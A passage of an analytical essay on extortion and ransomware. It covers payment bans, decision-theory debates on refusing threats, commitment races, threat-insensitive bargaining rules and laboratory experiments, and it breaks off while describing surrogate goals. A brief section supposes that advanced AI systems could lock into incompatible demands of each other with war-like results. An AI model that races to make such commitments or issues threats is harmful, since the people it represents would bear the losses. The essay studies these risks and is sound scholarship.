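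The ban works as long as an attack costs more than $400, so it still works if failed attempts raise the cost per demand to $1,000, as in an earlier example. If an attack costs $10, the ban works only if the chance that a random firm pays is below 1 in 20,000. Ten firms that each pay a fifth of the time keep that chance forty times too high.

A human attacker who can tell which firms are exempt goes after those ten and earns $36,000 on each attack. An automated attacker would save only $9,900 by skipping the banned firms, so it would check only if checking cost less than about $10 per firm. Checking would cost less than that if the ban covered all hospitals or town councils, because an attacker could identify them by name. In that case a partial ban can protect the firms it covers while leaving the others worse off. If the ban depended on a firm's finances, an attacker would find it harder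 to tell which firms were covered. In a commentary from RUSI, a British defense and security think tank, practitioners worried that rules with a threshold would lead attackers to lower their demands or turn to smaller firms.

### When never paying is best for one victim

A never-pay policy can reduce the number of threats a victim receives and spare the victim the further demands that paying would bring. These benefits matter because refusing a credible threat exposes the victim to harm that paying might have prevented.

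With the numbers used above (D at $100,000, R at $50,000, p at 0.95 and s at 0.9), each refusal costs $95,000 on average and each payment costs $60,000. Suppose that a company that pays has a 10 percent chance of a threat in a given year, so paying costs it an average of $6,000 a year. If human attackers avoid companies that refuse, and a never-pay policy therefore cuts that chance to 2 percent, the policy costs $1,900 a year. If automated attackers threaten everybody alike, the chance stays at 10 percent and the policy costs $9,500 a year. The policy has to prevent at least 37 percent of threats to be worth having, unless paying brings further demands.

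Paying may well do so, because it shows attackers who will pay. Dey and Lahiri's supplement adds this to their model by letting a payment raise the payer's own risk by more than everyone else's, and firms then become readier to refuse. (They also allow for the opposite, in which attackers leave past payers alone.) Writing F for the average cost of the further demands that a payment brings on the payer, refusing a demand is better when

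R + F > (p + s − 1) × D

In the example, refusing is justified only if F is above $35,000. If each further demand also costs the company $60,000, paying would have to raise the chance of another one by about 58 percentage points. Only about 8 percent of the paying victims that Meurs and colleagues studied are known to have faced a further demand, and in those attacks people had to spend time on each one. Software could make repeat demands much more common, but they would have to become several times more common to justify refusing in a case like this one. Refusing is much easier to justify if s is low. With s at 0.5, the company should refuse the $50,000 demand even if F is zero, because it should pay no more than $45,000.

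For a policy, the threats it prevents count as well. If a fraction f of threats still comes despite the policy, it is better than paying each time when

f × p × D < R + (1 − s) × D + F

When attacks take few resources to launch, f moves toward 1, and when threats take few resources to carry out, p moves toward 1. Both changes make never paying harder to justify for a victim acting alone, unless the same conditions also lower s or raise F. A victim whose backups make D small may not need a policy.

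### When never paying is best for everyone

If nobody ever paid, even a $10 attack would lose money. An attacker who ran a million of them would lose $10 million, and could use the same software more profitably elsewhere. No single firm can make every victim refuse, which is the main argument for a ban. Complete deterrence requires that the chance of payment be below k/R across all the victims the attacker can't tell apart, and that the attacker gain nothing from the harm itself. In Perdikakis's model, attackers can sell the stolen data when a victim refuses, so if the data sells for more than an attack costs, they would continue even if nobody paid.

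A ban can be worthwhile even if it doesn't deter every attack. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms and a $200,000 ransom, suppose that refusing always costs $300,000 and paying always works.

- Without a ban, a round of 1,000 attacks makes 200 firms pay and 800 refuse, which costs them $280 million in total.
- With the partial ban, two firms pay and 998 refuse, which costs $299.8 million.

If the automated attacker keeps attacking at the same rate, the ban costs victims nearly $20 million a round. But it cuts the attacker's income from $40 million to $400,000. If that loss of income leads to 7 percent fewer attacks, because some attackers leave for other crimes or have less to spend on new tools, the ban saves firms money overall. The required reduction is small because most victims in the example were already refusing to pay. If 80 percent had been paying, the ban would have to prevent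 more than a quarter of attacks.

For a whole population, then, never paying is best in either of two situations. In the first, compliance is close enough to complete to make attacks unprofitable, which takes far better compliance against a $10 attack than against a $4,000 one. In the second, attacks continue, but there are enough fewer of them to make up for the payments that victims could no longer make. Dey and Lahiri's condition for the second situation in their two-period model is that, for each payment, the saving to the payer is less than the added risk to all n firms:

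D − R < n × (rise in each firm's risk) × R

The left side is largest for firms such as hospitals, where refusing to pay can lead to deaths. The right side depends on how strongly attackers respond to money, which is an input to the models.

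## Arguments from decision theory for refusing to be extorted

A never-pay policy usually fails once a credible threat has arrived and paying would hurt the victim less than refusing. Fines or an outside trustee can hold a victim to the policy. Some philosophers and decision theorists argue that a rational victim could keep to it without either. Others think it can be rational to become a person who refuses, even though each actual refusal is a mistake.

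### Becoming someone whom threats can't move

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Opening it may not save them, because the robber could still kill the whole family to avoid being identified. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The blog post *Rational Irrationality* (2005) quotes what he then says: "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." The robber sees that no threat will make the man open the safe. A man in this state can't call the police either, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone and may as well leave.

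Parfit calls this Schelling's answer to armed robbery. Taking the drug is a commitment, since it removes the man's ability to give in, and it is plainly rational. But while the drug lasts he also burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and few people would call that rational.

*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes two people on a desert island, each of whom can see what the other is really like. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, which he hopes to use to enslave the other. The other protects himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer", someone who never gives in to threats. This works until the bomber has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. If the threat-ignorer ignores this threat too, they both die.

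The man might have done better to make an exception for disasters, but the bomber would have seen the exception and could have chosen to make only disastrous threats. Parfit concludes that it was rational for the man to become a threat-ignorer but would be irrational for him to act like one now.

### Gauthier's test for keeping a commitment

David Gauthier, Parfit's opponent in this debate, at first held that if a disposition is rational to acquire, acting on it is rational too, even in the coconut case. He narrowed this view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which proposes keeping a commitment only if you expect to end up better off than if you had never made one.

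Suppose two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. The first gets help with his harvest by sincerely promising to help with the second's. When his turn comes, helping takes work and gains him nothing, because he is about to move away and doesn't care about his reputation. Even if he helps, he is better off than if he had harvested alone, so by Gauthier's test he should keep his word.

A single failed threat does not pass the test, because if Alice presses her button after Bob refuses, she is worse off than if she had never threatened him. A policy of making threats can pass if the threatener gains more from the successful threats than they lose from the failed ones. Gauthier excludes "apocalyptic" threats, whose failure would lose the threatener more than the whole policy could gain. He suggests that the rational response to people who follow a policy of making threats may be "a policy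 of threat resistance", but doesn't work out the details.

In the earlier example, each refusal cost the company $95,000 on average and each payment $60,000. Suppose its never-pay policy has already prevented one threat that it would otherwise have paid to end, saving it $60,000. After one refusal, which costs $35,000 more than paying, the company is still $25,000 better off than if it had never had the policy. After a second refusal, it is $10,000 worse off, and under his test it should give up the policy unless it expects the policy to prevent more threats. If attackers threaten everyone regardless of policy, the policy has saved nothing and fails his test at the first threat.

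Parfit objects that even if the threat-ignorer's disposition once saved his life, that gives him no reason to act on it now when doing so would kill him. The disposition itself kept the bomber away, and the refusals that follow from it are only unwelcome side effects.

Gauthier's best reply is that no one can sincerely adopt a policy they expect to abandon. He uses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a rich man will pay you a million dollars at midnight if you then sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. By morning you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. If you know this at midnight, you can't sincerely intend to drink, and you don't get the money. Gauthier concludes that a rational person would drink. Similarly, a company that knows its directors will pay in an emergency can announce a never-pay policy but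 can't sincerely adopt one. Parfit answers that people can acquire dispositions they consider irrational, as the man with the drug does, though it may take an indirect and difficult method.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend refusal more strongly. They think that refusing can be the rational act even for a victim who is already holding the threat and will never face another. They illustrate this with a problem called mechanical blackmail. (An earlier version appears in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) as "Counterfactual Blackmail".)

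A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She predicts perfectly how people will respond, and she runs the program only against people she predicts will pay.

| What happens | Victim | Blackmailer |
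| --- | --- | --- |
| She predicts payment, runs the program, and the victim pays | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| She predicts refusal and doesn't run it | $0 | $0 |
| She predicts payment wrongly, and the victim refuses | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Suppose that the letter arrives. Three theories of rational choice give the following advice.

- Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best consequences. The program is already running, so refusing would cause a loss of $1,000,000 and paying a loss of $1,000. The victim should pay.
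- Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news to learn you had done. News that you had refused would mean that you were about to lose $1,000,000, so again you should pay.
- Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure that other people may have modeled, and asks which output would turn out best. If the victim's procedure says "pay" on receiving a letter, the blackmailer predicts this and the victim loses $1,000. If it says "refuse", she predicts that too and never runs the program. The victim should refuse.

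The blackmailer can therefore safely target people who follow causal or evidential decision theory. They would pay beforehand to be forced to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that functional decision theorists don't need to be forced, because they already act as they would have bound themselves to act.

A refuser never receives a letter from a perfect predictor, but could receive one from a predictor who makes mistakes. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 percent of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average. That is less than $1,000, so functional decision theory says to refuse, even though this victim knows the blackmailer has made a mistake and the refusal will cost $1,000,000. If the error rate is 0.11 percent, refusing costs $1,100 on average and the theory says to pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the higher rate as 0.011 percent, which seems to be a slip, since refusing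 would then cost only $110.)

Causal decision theory doesn't always recommend paying a letter writer. In another of their problems, a woman hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to her only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is clean and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she won't. An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying would be evidence that the house is clean. Causal and functional decision theorists refuse, because paying doesn't remove termites. This isn't extortion, since the predictor threatens no harm, but he can still get money from evidential decision theorists.

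### When carrying out the threat costs nothing

The blackmailer in this story predicts carefully because a mistake would cost her $1,000,000. Ignoring the attack cost k, she gains by running the program only if the chance that the victim pays is above

c / (c + R)

where c is what a refusal costs her and R is the $1,000 she demands.

| Cost to the blackmailer if the victim refuses | Chance of payment she needs |
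| --- | --- |
| $1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| $10,000 | 91% |
| $1,000 | 50% |
| $10 | 1% |
| $1 | 0.1% |
| $0 | Any chance at all |

If extortion takes no money or effort, the extorter has no reason to predict who will pay. She can run the program on everyone, including people who have sworn never to pay, so the main premise of the argument for refusing, that she avoids people she expects to refuse, no longer holds.

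Real victims would face a mixture of threateners. Some respond to the victim's policy, meaning that they would threaten a victim who pays but leave one who refuses alone. Call their share g. The rest threaten everybody. A victim who always pays loses $1,000 to each threatener. A victim who always refuses loses nothing to the responsive ones and $1,000,000 to each of the others, for an average of (1 − g) × $1,000,000. Refusing is better only if

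(1 − g) × $1,000,000 < $1,000

so g has to be above 99.9 percent.

| Share of threateners who respond to the victim's policy | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $0 | $1,000 |
| 99.95% | $500 | $1,000 |
| 99.9% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 99% | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 80% | $200,000 | $1,000 |
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

If even 1 threatener in 100 ignores the victim's policy, the victim loses ten times as much by refusing as by paying. Functional decision theory would then recommend paying, because it recommends whichever policy does better against the threateners who actually exist. If none of them respond to the victim's policy, the theory agrees with causal and evidential decision theory. So functional decision theory doesn't imply that people should never give in to extortion.

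For any harm D and ransom R, the condition is that g exceeds 1 − R/D. This is the earlier rule for never-pay policies in the simple case where the harm always follows a refusal (p = 1), payment always prevents it (s = 1), and paying brings no further demands. In that rule, f was the share of threats that still came despite the policy, which is 1 − g.

The threshold is 99.9 percent because the ransom is a thousandth of the harm. If the blackmailer asked for $500,000, refusing would be better whenever more than half of threateners responded. An extortionist can therefore weaken the case for refusing by asking for less. The case is stronger if paying invites further demands. If paying once leads to 100 demands for $1,000, paying costs $100,000 and the threshold drops to 90 percent. If payment doesn't prevent the harm at all, refusing is always better.

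Human extortionists seldom predicted in detail how a victim would reason, but their time was limited, so they favored people likely to pay, which had a similar effect. In the earlier example where a never-pay policy cut a company's yearly chance of a threat from 10 percent to 2 percent, g was 80 percent. That was well above the 37 percent the company needed, but it would be far too low in mechanical blackmail.

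A functional decision theorist might still refuse if many other victims reason the same way, because they are then in effect choosing together. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this idea to voting. In their example, voting costs $1,000, and ten people each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Functional decision theorists who know they all reason alike will vote.

If all victims reasoned alike and refused, the effect would be the same as if everyone obeyed a payment ban. As with a ban, though, a few victims who still paid could keep cheap attacks profitable, and those who refused would then suffer the threatened harm.

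### Objections to functional decision theory

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theory's advice "insane" even when threateners can predict who will pay. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain never to face such a situation again. Under functional decision theory, this person should not pay, because people who don't pay rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

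Part of the disagreement is about how to measure success. Those who pay do far better among people who have received the letter, but those who refuse may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer letters. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should care about the lifetime total, but points out that the best design would depend on the environment, which might contain someone who punishes functional decision theorists.

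He also suggests changing what an agent wants so that it refuses. A causal decision theorist with enough pride would rather be ruined than submit, and blackmailers who know this will stay away. In mechanical blackmail, the victim would have to value this pride at more than $999,000. When threats are free, though, pride has a drawback, because a proud victim refuses even threateners who never considered who the victim was, while a functional decision theorist would pay them.

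The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb on the left because she predicted you would take the right box. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box anyway, since people who would do that almost always find it empty and save $100. MacAskill thinks a theory should never recommend the worse option when you know exactly what each option leads to.

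Abram Demski, a defender of this family of theories, replied that we should judge a policy by the probabilities that applied before you saw the boxes. By that measure, taking the left box saves $100 almost every time, and is a mistake only if you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion. Whether this answers MacAskill depends on whether those earlier probabilities still matter to someone looking at the bomb.

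MacAskill's more practical objection is that predictors needn't model anyone's reasoning. Someone might predict your choice just from knowing whether you are Scottish or English. Under functional decision theory, the link between your choice and the prediction would then seem to be a correlation that you should ignore. Extortionists who choose victims by industry and revenue predict this way, so the theory may imply that those victims should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares haven't given a general account of when a prediction depends on a decision procedure in the way their theory requires, and they list this as an open problem.

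MacAskill prefers to evaluate people and acts separately, which leads back to Parfit's position that paying is still the best act once the blackmail letter has arrived, even though it may be best to be someone who refuses.

A 2026 essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, tries to end the dispute by dropping the claim that such refusals are rational. Nearly everyone agrees that you should bind yourself in advance if doing so would keep blackmailers away. The essay proposes making a single general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Keeping that commitment means acting as functional decision theory recommends. Whether people could keep it when their lives were at stake is, according to the essay, an empirical question.

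The two sides disagree less about extortion than the examples suggest. Both would tell a company to adopt a never-pay policy if it prevented enough threats. They disagree only about what the company should do if it is threatened anyway.

### What counts as a threat

A policy of ignoring threats needs a way to recognize them. One simple rule is to call an offer trade if it promises a benefit in return for something, and extortion if it promises to withhold a harm. The rule works well even in some strange cases. In a story that circulates among decision theorists, a few thousand tiny aliens announce that they are torturing a trillion simulated people and will stop only if humanity surrenders. The aliens would have no reason to do this if it couldn't influence anyone, so the torture is clearly a threat.

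The rule works less well for a noisy neighbor who offers to turn his music down for $10. If he plays it loudly because he likes it that way, this is an ordinary trade, even though he is offering to stop a harm. If he plays it loudly so that people will pay him to stop, it is extortion. In both cases the listener can either put up with the music or pay $10. Only the default differs, and the listener often can't observe it.

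Refusals can also look like threats. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A player who announces that he will reject anything below $5 is promising to hurt both of them to get more. "I will ignore all threats" has the same form, since the speaker is promising to act against his own interest so that others will change their behavior.

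One suggestion is to reject unfair offers only as often as necessary to make them unprofitable. If someone proposes to keep $6 of the $10, the other player accepts slightly less than five times in six, so the proposer expects slightly less than the $5 an even split would bring. Similarly, a victim of extortion could pay slightly less often than the break-even payment probability, k/R. With the earlier figures, that allows payment 2 percent of the time against human-run attacks, but only once in 20,000 against automated ones. When attacks are cheap, this strategy is nearly the same as never paying.

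Functional decision theorists can avoid part of the problem of defining extortion by asking whether refusing would make the demand less likely. They can leave open whether the noisy neighbor is an extortionist, but they still need to know whether he would stop playing loud music if nobody ever paid him.

### Who else is watching

Whether a threatener responds to a victim's policy also depends on who else might be threatened later. Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* contrasts extortion with brinkmanship, which is threatening to wreck a mutually beneficial deal unless one gets better terms. An extortionist with twenty targets may welcome one refusal, because punishing it frightens the rest, as in the reputation models. A brinkman with twenty potential partners gains nothing from wrecking one deal, because the other nineteen will prefer to deal with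 someone else.

The contrast depends on people being free to walk away from the brinkman. A small supplier can't walk away from a giant retailer that is its only possible customer, so the retailer's refusal to buy from it works much like extortion.

Armstrong considers how the number of threateners and the number of victims affect extortion.

| Threateners | Victims | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
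| One | One | Hard to say, because it depends on how credible each side seems to the other |
| One | Many | Extortion works, and even a victim known to refuse may be worth punishing |
| Many | One | The victim should resist, and the threateners have little reason to follow through |
| Many | Many | Several stable outcomes are possible |

A government that refuses to deal with hostage takers is roughly one victim facing many threateners. A company facing ransomware is in a weaker position, because each gang can carry out its threat against one company to make others believe it. Software that let one gang threaten far more companies would weaken their position further. A payment ban strengthens it, because if every company obeys, they act as a single victim.

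### Commitment races

If the side that binds itself first wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named this problem the commitment race. In Alice and Bob's game, suppose Alice can bind herself to press the button unless Bob pays $1,000, and Bob can bind himself never to pay. The table leaves out Alice's attack cost.

| | Bob can still pay | Bob is bound to refuse |
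| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice isn't bound | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| Alice is bound | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 |

If Alice sees that Bob has already committed to not paying, she leaves him alone. If Bob sees that Alice has already committed to pressing the button unless he pays, he pays. If they both commit without seeing what the other has done, she presses the button and they both lose.

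The risk each of them takes by binding blindly depends on c, Alice's cost of pressing. If c is $500, she gains on average by binding herself blindly as long as fewer than two-thirds of people like Bob are bound to refuse. If c is $1, she gains as long as fewer than 99.9 percent are. Bob is in a much weaker position. If Alice was going to bind herself but hasn't yet, binding himself saves him $1,000. If she already has, it costs him $9,000 more than paying. He should bind himself blindly only if there is less than a 10 percent chance that she already has.

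When carrying out a threat takes few resources, being reckless is less risky for the extortionist than for the victim. Extortionists can also move faster, since they can start a program in seconds, while a company has to agree on a policy and make attackers aware of it.

Functional decision theory was supposed to make races to commit first unnecessary, because its followers behave as if they had already bound themselves. But a threatener can reason the same way and adopt a policy of carrying out her threat whenever a victim refuses, expecting victims who understand this to pay. If each side treats the other's policy as a response to its own, both can expect the other to back down, and the theory doesn't determine which of them is right.

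The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that advanced AI systems might make incompatible demands of each other in high-stakes negotiations, with results as bad as war between great powers. Some proposals, such as surrogate goals, try to make this kind of collision less harmful instead of preventing it.

### Bargaining rules that give threats no weight

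Both sides could avoid the race by agreeing on a fair outcome that didn't depend on how much each could hurt the other. Nash's solution does depend on this, since Alice's button earns her $4,750. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* starts from a related rule, the CoCo value, which is based on a contest where each side tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. If Alice presses the button, she loses $500 and Bob loses $10,000, so she wins the contest by $9,500. The CoCo value gives her half of that, again $4,750.

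The ROSE value is a later proposal designed to remove this reward. Roughly, it calculates what each side could get without a deal by assuming that the other side would act for its own benefit, rather than do the most harm it could. According to one theorem, giving players buttons that destroy others' payoffs doesn't change anyone's payoff under the ROSE value, however powerful the buttons are and even if only one player has a working one, so Alice's button would earn her nothing.

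The rule can put honest sellers out of business. Suppose a baker will throw away a loaf if a customer doesn't buy it. He gains nothing by refusing to hand it over, so the ROSE value treats his refusal like a threat and sets the price at about one cent, even if the ingredients cost him $1. He can solve this by phoning the customer before he bakes. Not baking would then save him $1, so she would agree to pay $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she can agree to pay $2.02 if she does. The result therefore depends on when bargaining starts, which again raises the problem of defining the default.

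A decryption key is like the finished loaf, since the attacker has no use for it and can hand it over at almost no cost. The ransom would therefore be near zero if the two sides bargained from their positions at the moment of the demand, and the attacker would have nothing to sell if they bargained from their positions before the attack.

The ROSE value still permits some conditional threats, and nobody can force an extortionist to accept it. If Alice presses her button anyway, Bob still loses his $10,000. Following the rule only ensures that she gains nothing from him by pressing it.

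## Experiments with people and with language-model agents

In the simplest model of extortion, Alice won't press a button that costs her $500 and gains her nothing, so Bob can safely refuse to pay. In laboratory experiments, people often do carry out threats like Alice's, and their targets overestimate how often this happens.

### Threats that people carry out at a loss

In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) had 294 people at Virginia Tech play a game over $20. The first player shares the money or grabs most of it. If the first player grabs, the second player can accept what is left or punish by leaving both with nothing. The table shows two of the five versions of the payoffs, with the first player's payoff listed first.

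| What happens | Version where punishing costs $1 | Version where punishing costs $5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First player shares | $9 and $11 | $5 and $15 |
| First player grabs, second accepts | $19 and $1 | $15 and $5 |
| First player grabs, second punishes | $0 and $0 | $0 and $0 |

A second player who threatens to punish is in Alice's position. The demand R is always $10, because the first player gives up $10 by sharing. The execution cost c is the amount the second player would have kept by accepting, which ranges from $1 to $5.

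In half of the sessions, the second player could begin by sending the first player a message in their own words. Each person played 20 rounds in the same role with changing partners and was paid for one round chosen at random. If people cared only about money, second players would always accept, first players would always grab, and messages would change nothing.

| Cost of punishing | Shared, without messages | Shared, with messages | Grabbers punished, without messages | Grabbers punished, with messages |
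| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 68% | 85% | 65% | 50% |
| $2 | 65% | 75% | 48% | 50% |
| $3 | 35% | 63% | 38% | 31% |
| $4 | 14% | 35% | 23% | 24% |
| $5 | 8% | 25% | 8% | 20% |

People punished more often when it cost them less, as one would expect if cheaper execution makes threats more credible. But the demand also became less fair as the cost rose: the second player wants $11 of the $20 in the $1 version and $15 in the $5 version. The higher punishment rate could therefore be due to the lower cost, the fairer demand, or both. Some of the percentages are also rough because few first players grabbed in the cheapest version, and the 50 percent in the top row comes from 22 cases.

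A little over half of the messages were threats, such as "If you choose Grab, I will Punish." First players shared 66 percent of the time after a threat and 46 percent after any other message. When first players grabbed, second players punished 43 percent of the time if they had made a threat and 18 percent if they had not. Five further versions, in which the first player had to grab twice and the message came between the two grabs, gave similar results.

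Those figures probably overstate how much a threat affects the person who makes it, since people who already intend to punish are more likely to say so. Comparing sessions with and without messages avoids this problem. Across all ten versions, second players punished 30 percent of grabs in both kinds of session. The players also reported their plans before each game, including games where nobody grabbed. *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019), an earlier draft about the same experiment, reports that second players were about 6 percentage points more likely to plan to punish when they could send messages.

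### Anger in place of a commitment

Dufwenberg and colleagues explain the results by anger, which in their model depends on what a person expected. Suppose a second player in the $1 version expects $11 and the first player grabs. The most the second player can now get is $1, so the frustration is $10. The model then subtracts from the second player's satisfaction

θ × frustration × the other player's money

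where θ measures how strongly the person reacts to frustration. Punishing is worthwhile if θ is above 1/(10 × 19), or about 0.005. In the $5 version θ has to be above 5/(10 × 15), or about 0.033, so the same frustration moves fewer people to punish.

A second player who expected the grab isn't frustrated and accepts the dollar. Making a threat can therefore make it credible. If Alice threatens Bob and expects him to believe her, his refusal surprises her more, so she becomes angrier and more likely to follow through. The players' reported beliefs fit this account. Threats raised first players' estimates of the chance of punishment and second players' hopes of getting the larger share. Once the analysis controlled for first players' beliefs and plans, threats had no significant further effect on whether they shared.

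The evidence from other experiments is mixed. The 2019 draft describes a study by Croson and colleagues in which people who threatened to reject low offers received higher ones and rejected low offers more often. In another study, by Ellingsen and Johannesson, only five people had a chance to carry out a threat they had made, and only one did. Ellingsen and Johannesson suggested that people dislike inconsistency, which could also explain why someone carries out a threat, even if anger plays no part.

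Looking angry can also make a threat more credible. Players in *Credible Threats* exchanged only text, but in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, by Reed, DeScioli and Pinker, proposers in an ultimatum game saw a film clip of a face beside a written threat to reject low offers. When the threat demanded 70 percent of the money, proposers offered more if the face was angry. The expression made no difference when the threat demanded an even split, which was already credible. According to PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats, making them seem more credible*, 870 people took part online, with each pair dividing $1. Yoon (2025), in *Anger Expressions and Coercive Credibility in International Crises*, found a similar effect between states. Anger made the targets of threats think the threatener was more resolved, while threats without anger had little credibility and could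 backfire.

A program doesn't get angry, so these sources of credibility don't apply to it directly. We can infer little about p for a program from the 43 percent rate at which angry people followed through, because p could be anything from 0 to nearly 1, depending on how the attacker built the program.

### Victims who overestimate threats

Evidence about the people who were threatened probably carries over better, because victims and their managers are still human. In the sessions with messages, first players estimated the chance of punishment at about 60 percent in the simpler games, while second players planned to punish about 45 percent of the time.

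A first player who cares only about money does better to share if the chance of punishment is above 53 percent (10/19) in the $1 version or 67 percent (10/15) in the $5 version. In the $1 version, grabbing earned $9.50 on average in sessions with messages and sharing earned $9, so the choice made little difference. In the $5 version, grabbing earned about $12 and sharing earned $5, yet a quarter of first players shared. Those players gave up money to avoid a punishment that probably wasn't coming, unless the threats they received were much more convincing than the ones others ignored.

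The messages raised the second players' earnings and lowered the first players'. Each pair's combined earnings rose by $1.05 on average, because fewer pairs ended up with nothing.

### A ransomware game

Chen, Wang and Lang (2022), in *Coping with Digital Extortion*, studied whether messages can persuade people to protect themselves or refuse to pay. According to a working version by Chen and colleagues, they recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of one attacker and two defenders. Each group played 30 rounds of three steps each.

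1. Each defender has data worth 100 points and decides whether to spend 30 points on security, which cuts the chance that an attack succeeds from 80 percent to 30 percent.
2. The attacker sees both decisions. The attacker can then attack one defender and name a ransom, or stay out and collect 40 points.
3. If an attack succeeds, the defender pays the ransom or loses the data.

A defender who cares only about points pays any ransom up to 100, so the attacker asks for 100. An attack is then worth 80 points on average against an unprotected defender and 30 against a protected one. Staying out is worth 40, so the attacker attacks only if somebody is unprotected. Both defenders therefore buy security, and no attack happens.

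The researchers compared a baseline with four messages. Two told defenders what they should do, and two told them what people in earlier sessions had done.

| | Investment rate | Payment rate after a successful attack | Attack rate | Average ransom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| No message | 50% | 50% | 50% | 66 |
| "You should invest" | 73% | 59% | 41% | 59 |
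| "You should not pay" | 42% | 32% | 39% | 53 |
| "Defenders invested 73% of the time" | 61% | 58% | 42% | 64 |
| "Defenders refused to pay 62% of the time" | 54% | 47% | 42% | 58 |

Each row of results comes from 20 to 22 groups. Telling people what they should do changed the behavior the message targeted, but telling them what others had done had no statistically significant effect on that behavior. The attack rate was lower with every message, but none of these reductions was statistically significant.

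In the baseline, half of the defenders who lost their data refused to pay, although paying the average ransom of 66 would have saved them 34 points. Chen and colleagues compare this to rejecting an unfair split in the ultimatum game. The defenders may also have been trying to discourage attacks in later rounds.

The attackers departed from the theory as well. With half of the defenders paying an average of 66 points, an attack on an unprotected defender brought in only about

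80% × 50% × 66 = 26 points

which is less than the 40 points for staying out. Attackers still attacked in half of the rounds. The average hides groups where defenders paid more readily, so some of those attacks may have been sensible, but a payment rate that should have made attacking a bad choice plainly didn't stop it.

When defenders read messages telling them not to pay, attackers responded by lowering the average ransom from 66 to 53, which makes paying more tempting. Dey and Lahiri's model of payment bans gives a similar prediction for attackers who adjust their demands. Chen and colleagues conclude that falling ransoms offset much of the effect of such appeals. They also tried fining defenders who paid and letting defenders chat with each other, but neither significantly changed the investment or payment rate.

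The attacker in this game could attack only one defender per round and gave up 40 points to do it, so the design made the attacker's attention scarce. Those 40 points act as the attack cost k. If software reduced k to 10 points, attacking an unprotected defender would be profitable, since an attack brings in 26 points at the baseline payment rate and would bring in about 14 under the "should not pay" message. Chen and colleagues' analysis implies that if staying out were worth less than 30 points, a rational attacker facing defenders who always pay would attack even when both had bought security. Their experiment didn't test this case.

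### Small stakes and imagined attacks

The participants earned $4.30 on average for all 30 rounds, or about 14 cents a round, so refusing on principle cost a defender a few cents. A hospital that refuses can lose its patient records, and the fact that half of these players refused is not a good reason to expect half of hospitals to do the same. The experiment is better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its size. The appeals made attackers cheaper to pay off, and that incentive exists at any scale.

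Many studies of ransom payment ask people to imagine an attack, which lets researchers set the stakes as high as they like, but participants don't bear the consequences. In *Examining ransomware payment decision-making among small- and medium-sized enterprises* (2025), researchers gave a fictional case to 445 owners and managers. *Ransomware, Emotions, and the Decision to Pay* (2026) used the same method with a national sample of US adults to study how emotions affect whether people choose to pay.

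In The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Negotiating, Paying, and Reporting After Ransomware Victimisation*, 4,082 citizens and 2,501 entrepreneurs who had never been ransomware victims answered questions about a fictional attack. They were more willing to negotiate than actual victims had been. None of the citizens or freelancers who had suffered an attack negotiated, and only a few entrepreneurs did. Actual victims may have faced milder attacks than the fictional one or had better backups, which could explain part of the difference.

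The weakness of one-off games is that they leave out reputation. In *Credible Threats*, punishing a stranger couldn't frighten later targets, so the experiment measures only what people do out of anger or principle. Follow-through may therefore be lower in the laboratory than for a ransomware gang with the same costs and a reputation to protect. The laboratory also can't reproduce an attacker who threatens a million people at once, which is where the models suggest cheap threats matter most.

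### Giving an agent a harmless thing to fear

Surrogate goals are meant to reduce the harm from conflicting commitments without changing the bargaining. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017.

Suppose Bob leaves his decisions to an AI agent, and Alice can still spend $500 to press a button that destroys his $10,000. Bob gives the agent the surrogate goal of preventing Alice from burning $500 of her own money, and tells it to care about this exactly as much as about preventing her from pressing the button. Alice can now threaten to burn the $500 instead, and the agent is just as likely to pay her. The table leaves out her attack cost.

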